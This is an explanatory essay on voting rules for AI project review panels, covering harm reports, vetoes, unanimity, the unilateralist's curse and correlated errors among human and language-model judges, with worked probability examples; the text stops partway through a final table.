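# How review panels for AI projects can record judged harm separately from lack of support

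## What is lost when reviewers can only give or withhold support

A review panel is a group that judges a project before it goes ahead. Funders of AI research use panels to choose which grants to award, conferences use them to choose which papers to publish, and a company may have one that decides whether to release a new model. "Project" here means whatever is under review, including an experiment. Each reviewer usually marks the project separately, and then a fixed rule or a chairperson turns the marks into a decision.

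On many panels, a reviewer can only give support, perhaps on a scale, or withhold it. This is good enough when the worst a bad project can do is waste money. But some AI projects could do damage, and a reviewer who thinks a proposal is dangerous can only withhold support, just as one who thinks it is useless would. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work, has met this problem in its own grant rounds.

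### Three judgments and a zero point

A reviewer can conclude that approving a project would be better than refusing it (support), would make no worthwhile difference (indifference), or would make things worse (harm). A harm report is a reviewer's recorded judgment of the last kind. All three judgments compare the project with the status quo, meaning what happens if the panel refuses. In *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting. The Path-Revised Approval Choice*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014) describe approving an option in a vote as preferring it to an unstated default, which one can take to be leaving things as they are.

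The zero point on the scale is the status quo, which is what would happen if the panel refused the project. If a rival group will publish the same result next month, refusing the paper delays the result by a month, and the harm of approving it is only the harm done by that extra month of exposure. Reviewers can easily make the mistake of comparing the paper with a world in which nobody ever finds the result, which overstates the harm and probably the benefit too.

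Suppose five reviewers rate three projects and can only give or withhold support. Project A is an odd idea that one specialist believes in. Project B looks the same as Project A to four of the reviewers, but the fifth thinks it would give attackers a useful tool. Project C is solid and mildly useful, with a small drawback that one reviewer minds.

| Project | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Reviewer 5 | Sum |
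|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| B | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +5 |

If the form does not allow negative numbers, A and B each receive one +4 and four blanks, so no method of counting the ballots can justify funding one and refusing the other. If reviewers can record their full estimates, the outcome depends on the rule used to combine them.

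| Rule | Projects that pass |
|---|---|
| Champion rule with a bar of +3 | A and B |
| Majority of positive estimates | C |
| Positive sum | A and C |
| Champion rule, with a veto for any judged harm | A |

A champion rule approves a project if any one reviewer supports it strongly enough. This lets through unusual ideas that most reviewers are unenthusiastic about, but it also lets through project B despite the harm report. Majority rule rejects B, but only because four of the five reviewers were unenthusiastic, as they were about A. Both rules would give the same results if the −10 were a zero. Only the last two rules in the table respond to the harm report.

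### One blank, two judgments

Approval voting, in which each voter ticks as many candidates as they like, has a simple form of this problem. Talmon and Page (2021) observe in *Proportionality in Committee Selection with Negative Feelings* that a voter may leave a candidate unticked out of indifference or strong dislike, and that the ballots don't show which.

Counting only support can hide substantial opposition. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical election in which 100 voters fill a ten-seat committee. Sixty voters approve two groups of candidates. The other 40 are neutral about one group and opposed to the other. Every candidate in both groups has 60 approvals, so an approvals-only count ranks them equally, and an unlucky tie-break can give seats to all seven candidates in the opposed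 group. Subtracting disapprovals leaves each candidate in the neutral group at 60 but lowers each in the opposed group to 20. The paper also describes a real case from Warsaw, where residents of a large housing estate protested against a playground that had won funding in a citizens' vote on the city budget. Most such votes give residents no way to register opposition beforehand.

Theorists disagree about how to read a blank on an approval ballot. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025), which asks when a group of voters should have the power to block a candidate, assumes that voters disapprove of every candidate they leave unticked. On that reading, project A has four opponents, when in fact it has none.

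Review forms show the same merging in practice. The *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, assign the lowest of six overall scores to, among other things, "a paper with well-known results or unaddressed ethical considerations", so an unoriginal paper and a hazardous one can both get a 1. Reviewers can separately flag a paper for ethics review elsewhere on the form, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. NeurIPS also lists limited novelty and unaddressed ethical risks together as concerns about competition proposals, which reviewers rate with a single recommendation from 1 to 6.

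The *Review Meeting Procedures* (2008) of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, let panels mark an application "not recommended for further consideration" if it lacked significant scientific merit or posed serious hazards. The mark alone does not show which reason applied. Under NIH's *Submission review* guidance, reviewers do not score biohazards as such, but they add a special note about them to the written summary, which records the hazard separately.

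### What an abstention can mean

Adding a "harm" box to the form helps, but a blank can still mean several things. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, analyse a ballot on which voters give each candidate 1, 0 or −1 and the candidate with the highest total wins. A zero can mean indifference, abstention or "do not know", and a line left empty also counts as zero. They prove that the zeros have no effect on who wins under this rule.

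That can be a serious omission for a panel. The totals don't show why reviewers 2, 3 and 4 gave project B zeros. Perhaps all three looked hard at the risk and found nothing, in which case their zeros are evidence against the −10. Or perhaps none of them knows the field, and the −10 is the panel's only informed opinion.

Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, worries about the opposite error. An abstention can mean weak approval, or it can mean that the voter lacks the information to judge. If abstentions don't count against a candidate, one known only to his or her supporters can win, and Project A is in that position. Kemm proposes offering voters strong approval, weak approval and "no explicit approval", and requiring at least weak approval from a majority. This keeps out unknown candidates, but it again combines ignorance with disapproval,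 and a panel that adopted it would refuse both A and B.

Support can also mean "no objection", when a project passes unless somebody speaks against it. In Soviet elections after 1987, voters crossed off the names they did not want. In his essay *Approval Voting*, Robert Weber calls this equivalent to approving everyone left on the list. Alcantud and Laruelle point out that this is true only if every voter has a definite opinion of every candidate. Otherwise, the remaining names can include people the voters had never heard of. The default on a review form therefore determines whether a reviewer's ignorance counts for or against a project, even if the panel never considered what the default should be.

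The simplest fix is to stop requiring support and opposition to add up to the whole panel. In *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2011), the degrees of belief in a statement and in its opposite may total less than one, and the shortfall represents missing information. A panel could similarly report that project B had one reviewer for, one against and three who had not assessed the risk. The confidence score that NeurIPS collects, from 1 for an educated guess to 5 for certainty, is a step in that direction, but it applies to the whole review, and a reviewer may be sure of the mathematics and quite unsure of the danger.

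### Ways to record harm

The most direct method is to let reviewers give a negative score, which the panel adds to the other scores. This records both the direction and the size of the judgment. Kraiczy and colleagues list several systems that rank by approvals minus disapprovals, including Project Catalyst, where members vote on which proposals get funding, and Reddit. They also describe an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans approved, disapproved or abstained on ethical principles for an AI model built by Anthropic.

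Combining support and harm into one score requires deciding how much weight each gets, and the weights need not be equal. Alcantud and Laruelle give an example with six voters. One candidate has one supporter and five indifferent voters, and another has three supporters and three opponents. Subtracting opponents from supporters gives scores of 1 and 0, so the first candidate wins. If each supporter counts double, the scores become 2 and 3, so the second wins. Both rules pass the same basic consistency tests, and choosing between them means judging how much opposition should count against a candidate.

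A veto lets one reviewer stop a project. It records that the reviewer judged the project harmful, but not how harmful, which doesn't matter for B but is a problem for C. Suppose reviewers can vote yes, no or veto, and a project passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. If reviewer 5 vetoes every project they judge harmful, none of the three example projects passes. If reviewer 5 vetoes only in grave cases and votes no on C, C passes by four votes to one.

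With an advisory objection, the reviewer files a harm report that somebody must answer but that does not by itself stop the project. The report preserves the reviewer's reasoning, which a score or a veto can omit. Its weakness is that the panel can give a poor answer and let the project continue.

Last, a panel can use a priced vote, in which reviewers must spend something scarce, such as points from a yearly allowance, to object. *Approval Voting* explains why this might help. In a single free vote, a bare majority with slight preferences beats a minority with strong ones, whereas voters with a limited stock of votes for a series of elections might sit out the ones they care little about. Reviewer 5 could spend many points against B and none against C. In some of Kraiczy and colleagues' rules, voters instead "buy" candidates from equal budgets, and each candidate's opponents pay nothing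 but add a virtual tax that its supporters must cover.

### Why reviewers disagree

Which of these methods makes sense depends partly on why reviewer 5 gave B a −10. The reviewers may want the same outcome and differ only in what they know, which economists call common values. In that case, their five numbers for B are estimates of the same quantity, and reviewer 5 has either noticed something the others missed or made a mistake. Discussion should help, because the others would change their estimates if reviewer 5 had a good argument.

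Under private values, reviewers want different outcomes even when they know the same facts. Reviewer 1 may care most about the progress of a research field, and reviewer 5 about the people the project would harm. More evidence will not resolve this disagreement. The sum of their estimates is then a total of gains and losses to different people, if their units are comparable at all, and the reviewers are arguing over how much one person may lose for another's gain. Real panels presumably disagree about both facts and values.

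The harm in B may also be a public bad, which affects everyone in a group and which no member can opt out of. Cheaper cyberattacks are an example. A public bad reaches people who had no seat on the panel, and a reviewer who objects but is outvoted cannot escape it by staying away from the project. A wasted grant, by contrast, is a loss to the funder, who chose to take the risk.

A rule is truthful, or strategy-proof, if no reviewer can gain by misreporting. The positive-sum rule is not truthful. The other four reviewers give C a total of +6, so reviewer 5, whose real estimate is −1, can block C by writing −6 or lower.

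### Are disapproval votes redundant?

The political scientist Steven Brams studied negative votes in the 1970s. According to Talmon and Page's summary, he proved that disapproval votes are redundant when a candidate needs no minimum number of approvals to win. With three candidates, for example, a vote against the third has the same effect on the gaps between their scores as a vote for each of the other two, and only those gaps matter if somebody must win.

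Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, reached a similar result for three or more candidates. He compared ordinary approval voting with a ballot that also allows votes against, assuming in both cases that one candidate must win. If all voters use dominant strategies, which serve them at least as well as any other strategy whatever other voters do, both ballots produce the same outcome. On the second ballot, such voters never abstain on any candidate, so with *n* voters, a candidate with *a* approvals has *n* − *a* disapprovals and a net score of 2*a* − *n*. Ranking candidates by net score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by approvals.

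However, Alcantud and Laruelle cite a field experiment during the 2012 French presidential election in which voters did abstain when they had the option, perhaps because they would rather say nothing than express a random or false opinion. For a review panel, the larger difficulty is the minimum number of approvals a project needs. Suppose the minimum is two, and A has one approval and B has two. Reviewer 5 wants to stop B and has no opinion of A, but can only give or withhold support. If Reviewer 5 approves A and C to lower B's relative standing, B still passes with its two approvals, and A now passes too.

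Panels have such a bar because they are free to refuse everything. A funder can hold money over to the next round, and a company can decide not to release a model. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to judge papers on their own merits and not to try to match the conference's acceptance rate. Camps and colleagues describe two voting systems that make the bar explicit. In Swiss referendums with competing proposals, a proposal must first get more approvals than disapprovals, and voters' preferences between the proposals matter only if more than one passes that test. The Debian Project, a volunteer organisation that makes a free operating system, has since 1998 included refusal on its ballots as a default option, usually "further discussion" or "none of the above". Ranking a proposal below that option marks it as unacceptable to the voter, and so serves as a harm report.

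The redundancy argument still partly holds when the bar does not limit which applications are funded. If a grant round must spend its whole budget and has far more good applications than money, it is close to a contest for a fixed number of places, and a negative mark mainly reorders the list. But the equivalence holds only if reviewers are willing to mark every application up or down, and most reviewers of projects A and B had no such opinion to give.

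## How errors of judgment affect champion, veto and averaging rules

A reviewer who calls a project harmful may have misread it, and so may a reviewer who loves it. One person's mistake can determine the outcome under a champion rule or a veto, whereas averaging dilutes it with the other reviewers' marks. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked out the consequences of such mistakes among people who share the same values.

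### The unilateralist's curse

In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so everyone lives with the effects of a decision based on the most optimistic estimate. In a historical case, Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, though many other people could have done the same and had not.

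If a project is bad, the chance that somebody wrongly thinks it good rises with the number of people who can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average.

In this model, a project has a true value *V*, which is positive if the project is better than the status quo. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if their estimate is above zero. If each person has a chance *p* of judging a bad project to be good, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

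Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. Each person approves the project only if their error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person approves is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

A champion rule depends on the highest estimate, which moves further above the truth as the panel grows. Larger groups have the opposite effect on majority votes, according to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The average estimate also gets closer to the truth.

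The table gives the error rates for five reviewers, for a bad project worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

| Rule, with the bar at zero | Bad project passes | Good project refused |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority | 3% | 3% |
| Average | 1% | 1% |
| Any negative estimate triggers a veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority errs only if at least three of the five reviewers make the same mistake. The average errs even less often. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.45 (1 divided by the square root of 5), so it must be off by more than two standard deviations to give the wrong result.

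The last row is the first row with the signs reversed. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse also applies when any member of a group can spoil a project, as in the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. A veto is the cautious option only if little is lost by refusing good projects. With ten reviewers, the good project fails 82% of the time. With five reviewers, even a project worth +2 fails 11% of the time.

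### Where to set the bar for a veto

The obvious fix is to ask reviewers to veto only when they think the harm is substantial. A project would then pass unless at least one reviewer's estimate fell below a negative threshold.

| Veto only below | Bad project passes | Good project refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 58% |
| −0.5 | 0.3% | 29% |
| −1 | 3% | 11% |
| −1.5 | 16% | 3% |
| −2 | 42% | 0.7% |

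The best bar depends on how much worse it is to approve the bad project than to refuse the good one. Call that ratio *κ*, and suppose for now that good and bad projects are equally common. The panel then wants to minimise the chance of refusing a good project plus *κ* times the chance of passing a bad one. If the bar is −*t*, that sum is

1 − Φ(*t* + 1)^5 + *κ* Φ(*t* − 1)^5,

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The best bar is −1.14 if the two errors are equally costly, −0.69 if a wrong approval is ten times as costly, and −0.31 if it is a hundred times as costly. In these units, reviewer 5's −1 for project C would not justify a veto in the first case but would in the other two.

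Bad projects may also be rarer than good ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, account for this by multiplying the cost ratio by the odds that a project is bad. If the cost ratio of a wrong approval to a wrong refusal is ten, and there are ten good projects for every bad one, *κ* is again 1 and the lenient bar of −1.14 is best.

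Bostrom and colleagues calculate a threshold for people who can each act alone, assuming that true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two such people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold is 1. By symmetry, each of four people with a veto should use it only if their estimate is below −1.

But a well-chosen veto bar is still worse than a well-chosen average. When a wrong approval is a hundred times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best veto bar passes the bad project 0.09% of the time and fails the good one 39% of the time. Approving projects whose average estimate is above 0.46 lowers these figures to 0.05% and 11%. The average does better because a veto rule uses only the lowest of the five estimates, while the average captures all the information they contain about the project's value when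 their errors are normal and independent and have the same spread.

Counting votes also works fairly well. In the same example, a simple majority is the best yes-or-no rule until a wrong approval is about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. Above that ratio, the panel should require four votes out of five, and it should require all five only when a wrong approval is more than about 150 times as bad. So high stakes alone are a weak argument for giving every reviewer a veto. A better argument would have to rest on how real panels differ from the model.

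### When reviewers make the same mistake

Reviewers who trained in the same field or read the same misleading summary may well share an error. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.5, the bad project passes a majority vote 11% of the time instead of 3%, and an average 10% of the time instead of 1%. The champion rule improves, passing the bad project 41% of the time instead of 58%, because overlapping errors give fewer separate chances for a large overestimate. The strict veto, which is mainly meant to block bad projects, passes this one 1.5% of the time instead of 0.01%, because whatever misleads one reviewer often misleads all five.

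Adding reviewers can lower the error rate of a majority vote only so far. Li and Hai show that if each reviewer is right with probability *p* and the correlation between reviewers is *ρ*, the error rate cannot fall below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*). For the reviewers in this example, who are each right 84% of the time, that minimum is 8%.

The recent measurements come from panels of language models, which organisations increasingly use as judges. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on items with known answers, such as programs in which the researchers had planted bugs. The judgments underlying the votes had an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer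 than one expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges are equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent ones. Both figures fit a standard formula, in which *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer, so choosing more accurate models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. A panel of AI reviewers that all report no danger may therefore provide little more assurance than two of them would. Human reviewers may be more varied, although these studies did not measure them. Deliberate variety also helps. *More, better or different?* (2024) shows that negatively correlated errors, where one person tends to be right when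 another is wrong, raise the accuracy that a majority vote can guarantee.

A panel that cannot measure these correlations can still set a sensible threshold. When Li and Hai compared rules on fresh items, about four-fifths of the total improvement over a simple majority came from using a threshold that reflected how serious each kind of error was, and the rest came from allowing for correlation.

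### When one reviewer knows more

The model also cannot explain project B. If every reviewer's error had a standard deviation of 1, two reviewers' scores would almost always be within three points of each other, but reviewers 1 and 5 scored it fourteen points apart. If they share the same values, at least one of them must be badly informed.

Suppose one reviewer is a specialist whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other four are guessing, with a standard deviation of 3. The bad project passes an average 20% of the time and a majority vote 15% of the time, but the specialist alone would pass it only 2% of the time. The average is now worse than the majority because the guesses include large numbers that outweigh the specialist's estimate. If any negative estimate triggers a veto, the good project fails 85% of the time, mostly because of the reviewers who are guessing.

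*Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) builds on an earlier model by Csaszar and Eggers, who found that majority voting usually beats averaging when a panel judges one project at a time. The paper studies panels that must choose a few projects from many. If the budget is tight, simple approval votes do badly, averaging does better, and adding up each reviewer's rankings often does better still. Handing the decision to an expert works best only if the organisation knows who the right expert is. Rankings are a problem for a panel worried about harm because they have no zero point, so the worst of ten good projects and a dangerous project can each come last.

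If the panel knows how accurate each reviewer is, it can weight their votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) cites a proof that, under some assumptions, a weighted majority is the best rule for yes-or-no questions. The right weight for a reviewer who is correct with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A specialist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, while four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time get a combined weight of 1.6. The specialist's vote therefore outweighs the other four whether it is a "yes" or a "no", which is an argument for delegating the question to the specialist rather than giving them a veto.

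### When one feature makes a project disastrous

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, but the value of early-stage companies has a much heavier tail. Most fail and a few make enormous sums. In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 35 large American venture capital firms and found that 60% let a single partner commit the firm to a company at the earliest stage. Another 30% allowed this unless somebody vetoed it. The firms moved towards majority or unanimous votes for more mature companies.

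Their explanation is that each partner sees a different aspect of a company, such as its team or its product, and that these aspects add up to its value. If the aspects have light tails, an outstanding company is usually good in most respects, and a majority will notice. If they have heavy tails, an outstanding company is more likely to be extraordinary in one respect and mediocre in the others, so most partners will vote against it. In an example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of finding at least one company that returns ten times the money is 56% under a champion rule, 20% under a majority rule and 15% under unanimity. The later journal version, *Catching outliers*, says that the champion rule is best only if the tails are heavy enough. The rule's advantage also depends on partners not using it to push pet projects.

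Applying the argument for champions to harms instead of benefits gives a better reason for vetoes than high stakes alone. If disasters usually come from one terrible feature, and only one of five reviewers can see it, the other four reviewers' bland assessments are no reason to ignore that reviewer's. Project B could be such a case. The arguments for champions and vetoes can both hold, in which case a panel would want champions for unusual benefits and vetoes for unusual harms.

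If the value of a project is the sum of what the reviewers see, a panel with honest numerical estimates can add them up, and B's total of −6 is enough to refuse it. Champions and vetoes are most useful when reviewers can only vote yes or no. Although heavy tails in the harms are a reason to take a lone −10 seriously, it is more likely to be a mistake if the reviewers' *errors* also have heavy tails. Nobody can tell which it is from the score alone, so somebody has to ask reviewer 5 for reasons.

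### Talking before deciding

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest sharing data and reasoning as a remedy. In the five-person example, perfect sharing would give the panel one joint estimate as good as the average, with a 1% chance of passing the bad project. But if four reviewers merely defer to whoever speaks first, the panel's judgment is only as good as one person's, and the chance rises to 16%. Sharing can itself be dangerous, since reviewer 5 might have to explain how attackers would use project B. People often still disagree after thorough discussion.

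*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) draws on more than 18,500 scores from an American startup accelerator. Judges first scored written applications alone. Later they met as a panel to interview the founders and discuss the company, then scored it separately. When judges scored applications alone, they gave scores 8–11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling. This preference disappeared in the group rounds. Companies that got in because of their group scores were less likely to close, and raised more money, than companies that would have got in on the solo scores.

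This is encouraging, but discussion may explain only part of the result. The group scores also drew on interviews, and the companies selected using those scores received the accelerator's investment while the comparison companies did not. The investment also complicates the comparison of averages with champions. Companies chosen by average score failed less often than those with the highest single score, perhaps partly because of the investment. However, the champion rule seemed better at identifying the rare huge successes, even though the companies that only this rule would have picked did not receive the investment.

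### Correcting for the curse, and whether to bother

Another remedy, which requires no discussion, is for people who could act alone to ask what must be true if their choice matters. A lone champion changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against the project, which is evidence that the champion is wrong. Likewise, a veto changes the outcome only if nobody else would have used one. Bidders at auctions reason similarly when they lower their bids to avoid overpaying.

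*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that informal discussions of the curse often forget this. The essay imagines people deciding separately whether to write a risky paper, and proves that following one's own impression is not an equilibrium, because if everybody else did so, each person would do better to stay silent. But if everyone stayed silent regardless of their impressions, their silence would carry no information, and each person should trust their own impression again. In equilibrium, people act on a favourable impression only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each person with a favourable impression should write with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formula, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A majority vote would do much better, getting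 it wrong less than 2% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that few people can do such calculations, so they also propose that people defer to the group in how they act but keep their own opinions. People could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would waste everyone else's information.

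A panel that votes has already done this internally, but an applicant it refuses can go to another panel. If five funders each use the average of five independent reviewers, the chance that at least one funds the bad project is about 6%, compared with 1% for a single funder. Bostrom and colleagues note a similar problem with national laws, where the most permissive country can determine what happens. They also ask whether a vote should include people who will bear the consequences but could not carry out the project themselves.

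The main objection to a rule of conformity is that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises this objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. It replies that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past only because other pressures made people too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* answers that those pressures are still strong, since dissenters risk their funding and friendships, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. One commenter suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would suit a panel whose members write independent assessments before they vote.

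Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong worries more about rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. For a review panel, reliable later checks reduce the harm from a wrong approval, and so lower *κ*. An early experiment that others will examine before anyone uses it can therefore have a lenient veto bar. Publishing a dangerous method needs a stricter one, because nobody can take it back.

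## Why a separate veto option can beat a unanimity rule

Under a unanimity rule, a project passes only if every reviewer votes yes, so a reviewer with a small doubt can express it only by vetoing the project. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed, for juries, that this makes unanimity a poor way to combine what people know. A juror's vote to convict corresponds to a reviewer's vote to approve. Adding a third option that lets reviewers vote no without vetoing removes most of the problem.

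### Unanimity among reviewers who think ahead

Suppose three reviewers want the same outcome, good and bad projects are equally common, and each reviewer independently reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. If they vote sincerely, each following their own reading, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Unanimity approves a good project only 34.3% of the time, because all three reviewers must read it correctly, but it approves a bad project only 2.7% of the time.

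But reviewers who understand the unanimity rule won't vote sincerely. If a reviewer's own reading is adverse, voting no changes the result only when the other two vote yes, since otherwise the project fails anyway. If those two vote sincerely, there are two favourable readings and one adverse one, so the project has a 70% chance of being good. The reviewer should therefore vote yes.

If everyone always voted yes, however, the votes would carry no more information than universal silence did in the risky-paper example. In equilibrium, where no reviewer gains by changing their behaviour alone, reviewers with a favourable reading vote yes. Those with an adverse reading vote yes with a probability *a* that makes them indifferent between the two votes:

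0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*a*)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*a*)²

The left side is the chance that the project is good, given an adverse reading, times the chance that the other two reviewers vote yes on a good project. The right side is the same product for a bad project. The solution is *a* = 0.31. A good project now passes 50% of the time and a bad one 14%. The panel is right slightly more often than under sincere unanimity (68% instead of 66%), but it lets through five times as many bad projects.

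Larger panels make this problem with the unanimity rule worse. A reviewer with an adverse reading votes yes 58% of the time on a panel of five and 81% of the time on a panel of eleven, because yes votes from more colleagues seem to represent more favourable readings.

| Reviewers | Unanimity: good project passes | Unanimity: bad project passes | Majority: good project passes | Majority: bad project passes |
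|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 51% | 18% | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 52% | 21% | 92% | 8% |

Even a panel of five reviewers approves more bad projects under a unanimity rule than under a majority vote. As the panel grows, the approval rate for bad projects approaches 23% under unanimity and zero under majority vote. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this persistent error under unanimity the "Jury Paradox".

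### Evidence that varies in strength

In this model, each reviewer gets one of two readings, so nobody has overwhelming evidence. Duggan and Martinelli let the evidence vary continuously in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*. In the 1998 working paper, they concluded that the error rate under unanimity stays above some minimum, however large the jury. In the narrower published result (2002), the error persists only if there is a limit to how strong one juror's evidence can be. Without such a limit, a large enough panel judging a bad project will almost certainly include somebody whose evidence outweighs everyone else's yes votes.

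The normally distributed errors in the previous section have no such limit. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, those five reviewers did best to veto only if their estimate was below −1.14. Duggan and Martinelli's results imply that strategic reviewers would choose this threshold without instructions, because when reviewers share the same values, the equilibrium is also the best common strategy. The panel then errs 6.6% of the time, averaged over the good and the bad project. Twenty reviewers would reduce this to about 3%, but five reviewers voting by simple majority do as well. Unanimity can work when strong evidence is possible, but it needs more reviewers than a simple majority to be as accurate.

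### Adding a third option

*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) compares majority rule, unanimity rule and the three-option vote in a model where some voters may object for reasons of their own.

An odd number *n* of reviewers, at least three, must decide on a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private reading, favourable or adverse, and the readings are independent given whether the project is good or bad. A favourable reading is *b* times as likely for a good project as for a bad one, and an adverse reading is *r* times as likely for a bad project as for a good one. If readings are right 70% of the time for both good and bad projects, *b* and *r* are both 7/3.

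Common-value reviewers lose 1 if the panel approves a bad project or rejects a good one. Private-value reviewers lose 1 whenever the panel approves a project, good or bad, so they always prefer the status quo. Each reviewer has the same chance of being a private-value type. Reviewers know their own type but not their colleagues', and they don't talk before voting.

Reviewers can vote yes or no under a majority rule, and yes or veto under a unanimity rule. The three-option ballot described earlier lets them vote yes, no or veto, and a project needs a majority of yes votes and no vetoes to pass.

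Private-value reviewers veto whenever they can, and vote no under majority rule. In the three-option vote, one private-value reviewer is therefore enough to make the project fail, however the others vote. The common-value reviewers' votes matter only when everyone on the panel shares their values, so they can vote as if they knew everyone did.

Suppose all three reviewers in the first example have common values, and one has an adverse reading while the other two vote sincerely. Choosing no over yes changes the outcome only if the other two split. Two of the three readings are then adverse and the project is probably bad, so the reviewer should not vote yes. Choosing veto over no changes the outcome only if the other two both vote yes. Two readings are then favourable and the project is probably good, so the reviewer should not veto. The honest "no" is therefore best. The panel then decides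 correctly 78.4% of the time, the same as under majority rule, and any private-value reviewer could still have vetoed the project.

### When common-value reviewers use the veto

The result changes if adverse readings are much more informative than favourable ones. In an example with five reviewers, *b* is 2, so a favourable reading is twice as likely for a good project as for a bad one.

| Strength of an adverse reading (*r*) | Reviewers with a favourable reading | Reviewers with an adverse reading |
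|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Yes | No or yes, at random |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | Yes | No |
| 2.8 to 4.7 | Yes or no, at random | No |
| 4.7 to 16 | Yes or no, at random | No or veto, at random |
| Above 16 | Yes | Veto |

Reviewers vote sincerely without using the veto when *r* is between *b*^((*n*−1)/(*n*+1)) and *b*^((*n*+1)/(*n*−1)), which are 1.6 and 2.8 here. Below that range, an adverse reading is so weak that reviewers sometimes ignore it. Above it, a favourable reading is relatively weak, so some reviewers with a favourable reading vote no to compensate.

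The last boundary is *b*^(*n*−1), or 16. Four favourable readings multiply the odds that the project is good by 2⁴ = 16, so an adverse reading that divides the odds by more than 16 outweighs all four. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) calls such a reading "decisive". Anyone who has one should veto, and the three-option vote and unanimity then give identical results.

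Below that boundary, the three-option vote has a second equilibrium, in which nobody votes no. A single no then can't prevent a majority of yes votes, so it has the same effect as a yes, and the panel behaves as it would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues think this equilibrium is unlikely to last. If reviewers with adverse readings vote no even occasionally, a no can affect the result again, and others in the same position prefer it to a yes or a veto. Their laboratory tests support this view. A panel could still encourage the better equilibrium by telling reviewers that "no" is the normal way to express a doubt.

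### Rare but strong evidence of danger

Project B may have a flaw that is hard to find. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of spotting it in a bad project and a 0.1% chance of wrongly seeing one in a good project. An adverse reading is then very strong evidence that the project is bad (*r* = 100), while a favourable reading is weak evidence that it is good (*b* = 1.11), because most reviewers find nothing in either case. Four favourable readings multiply the odds that the project is good by only 1.5, so one reviewer who finds the flaw should veto.

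| Rule | Good project refused | Bad project passes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, sincere | Almost never | 99% |
| Majority, strategic | 27% | 63% |
| Three-option vote | 0.5% | 59% |

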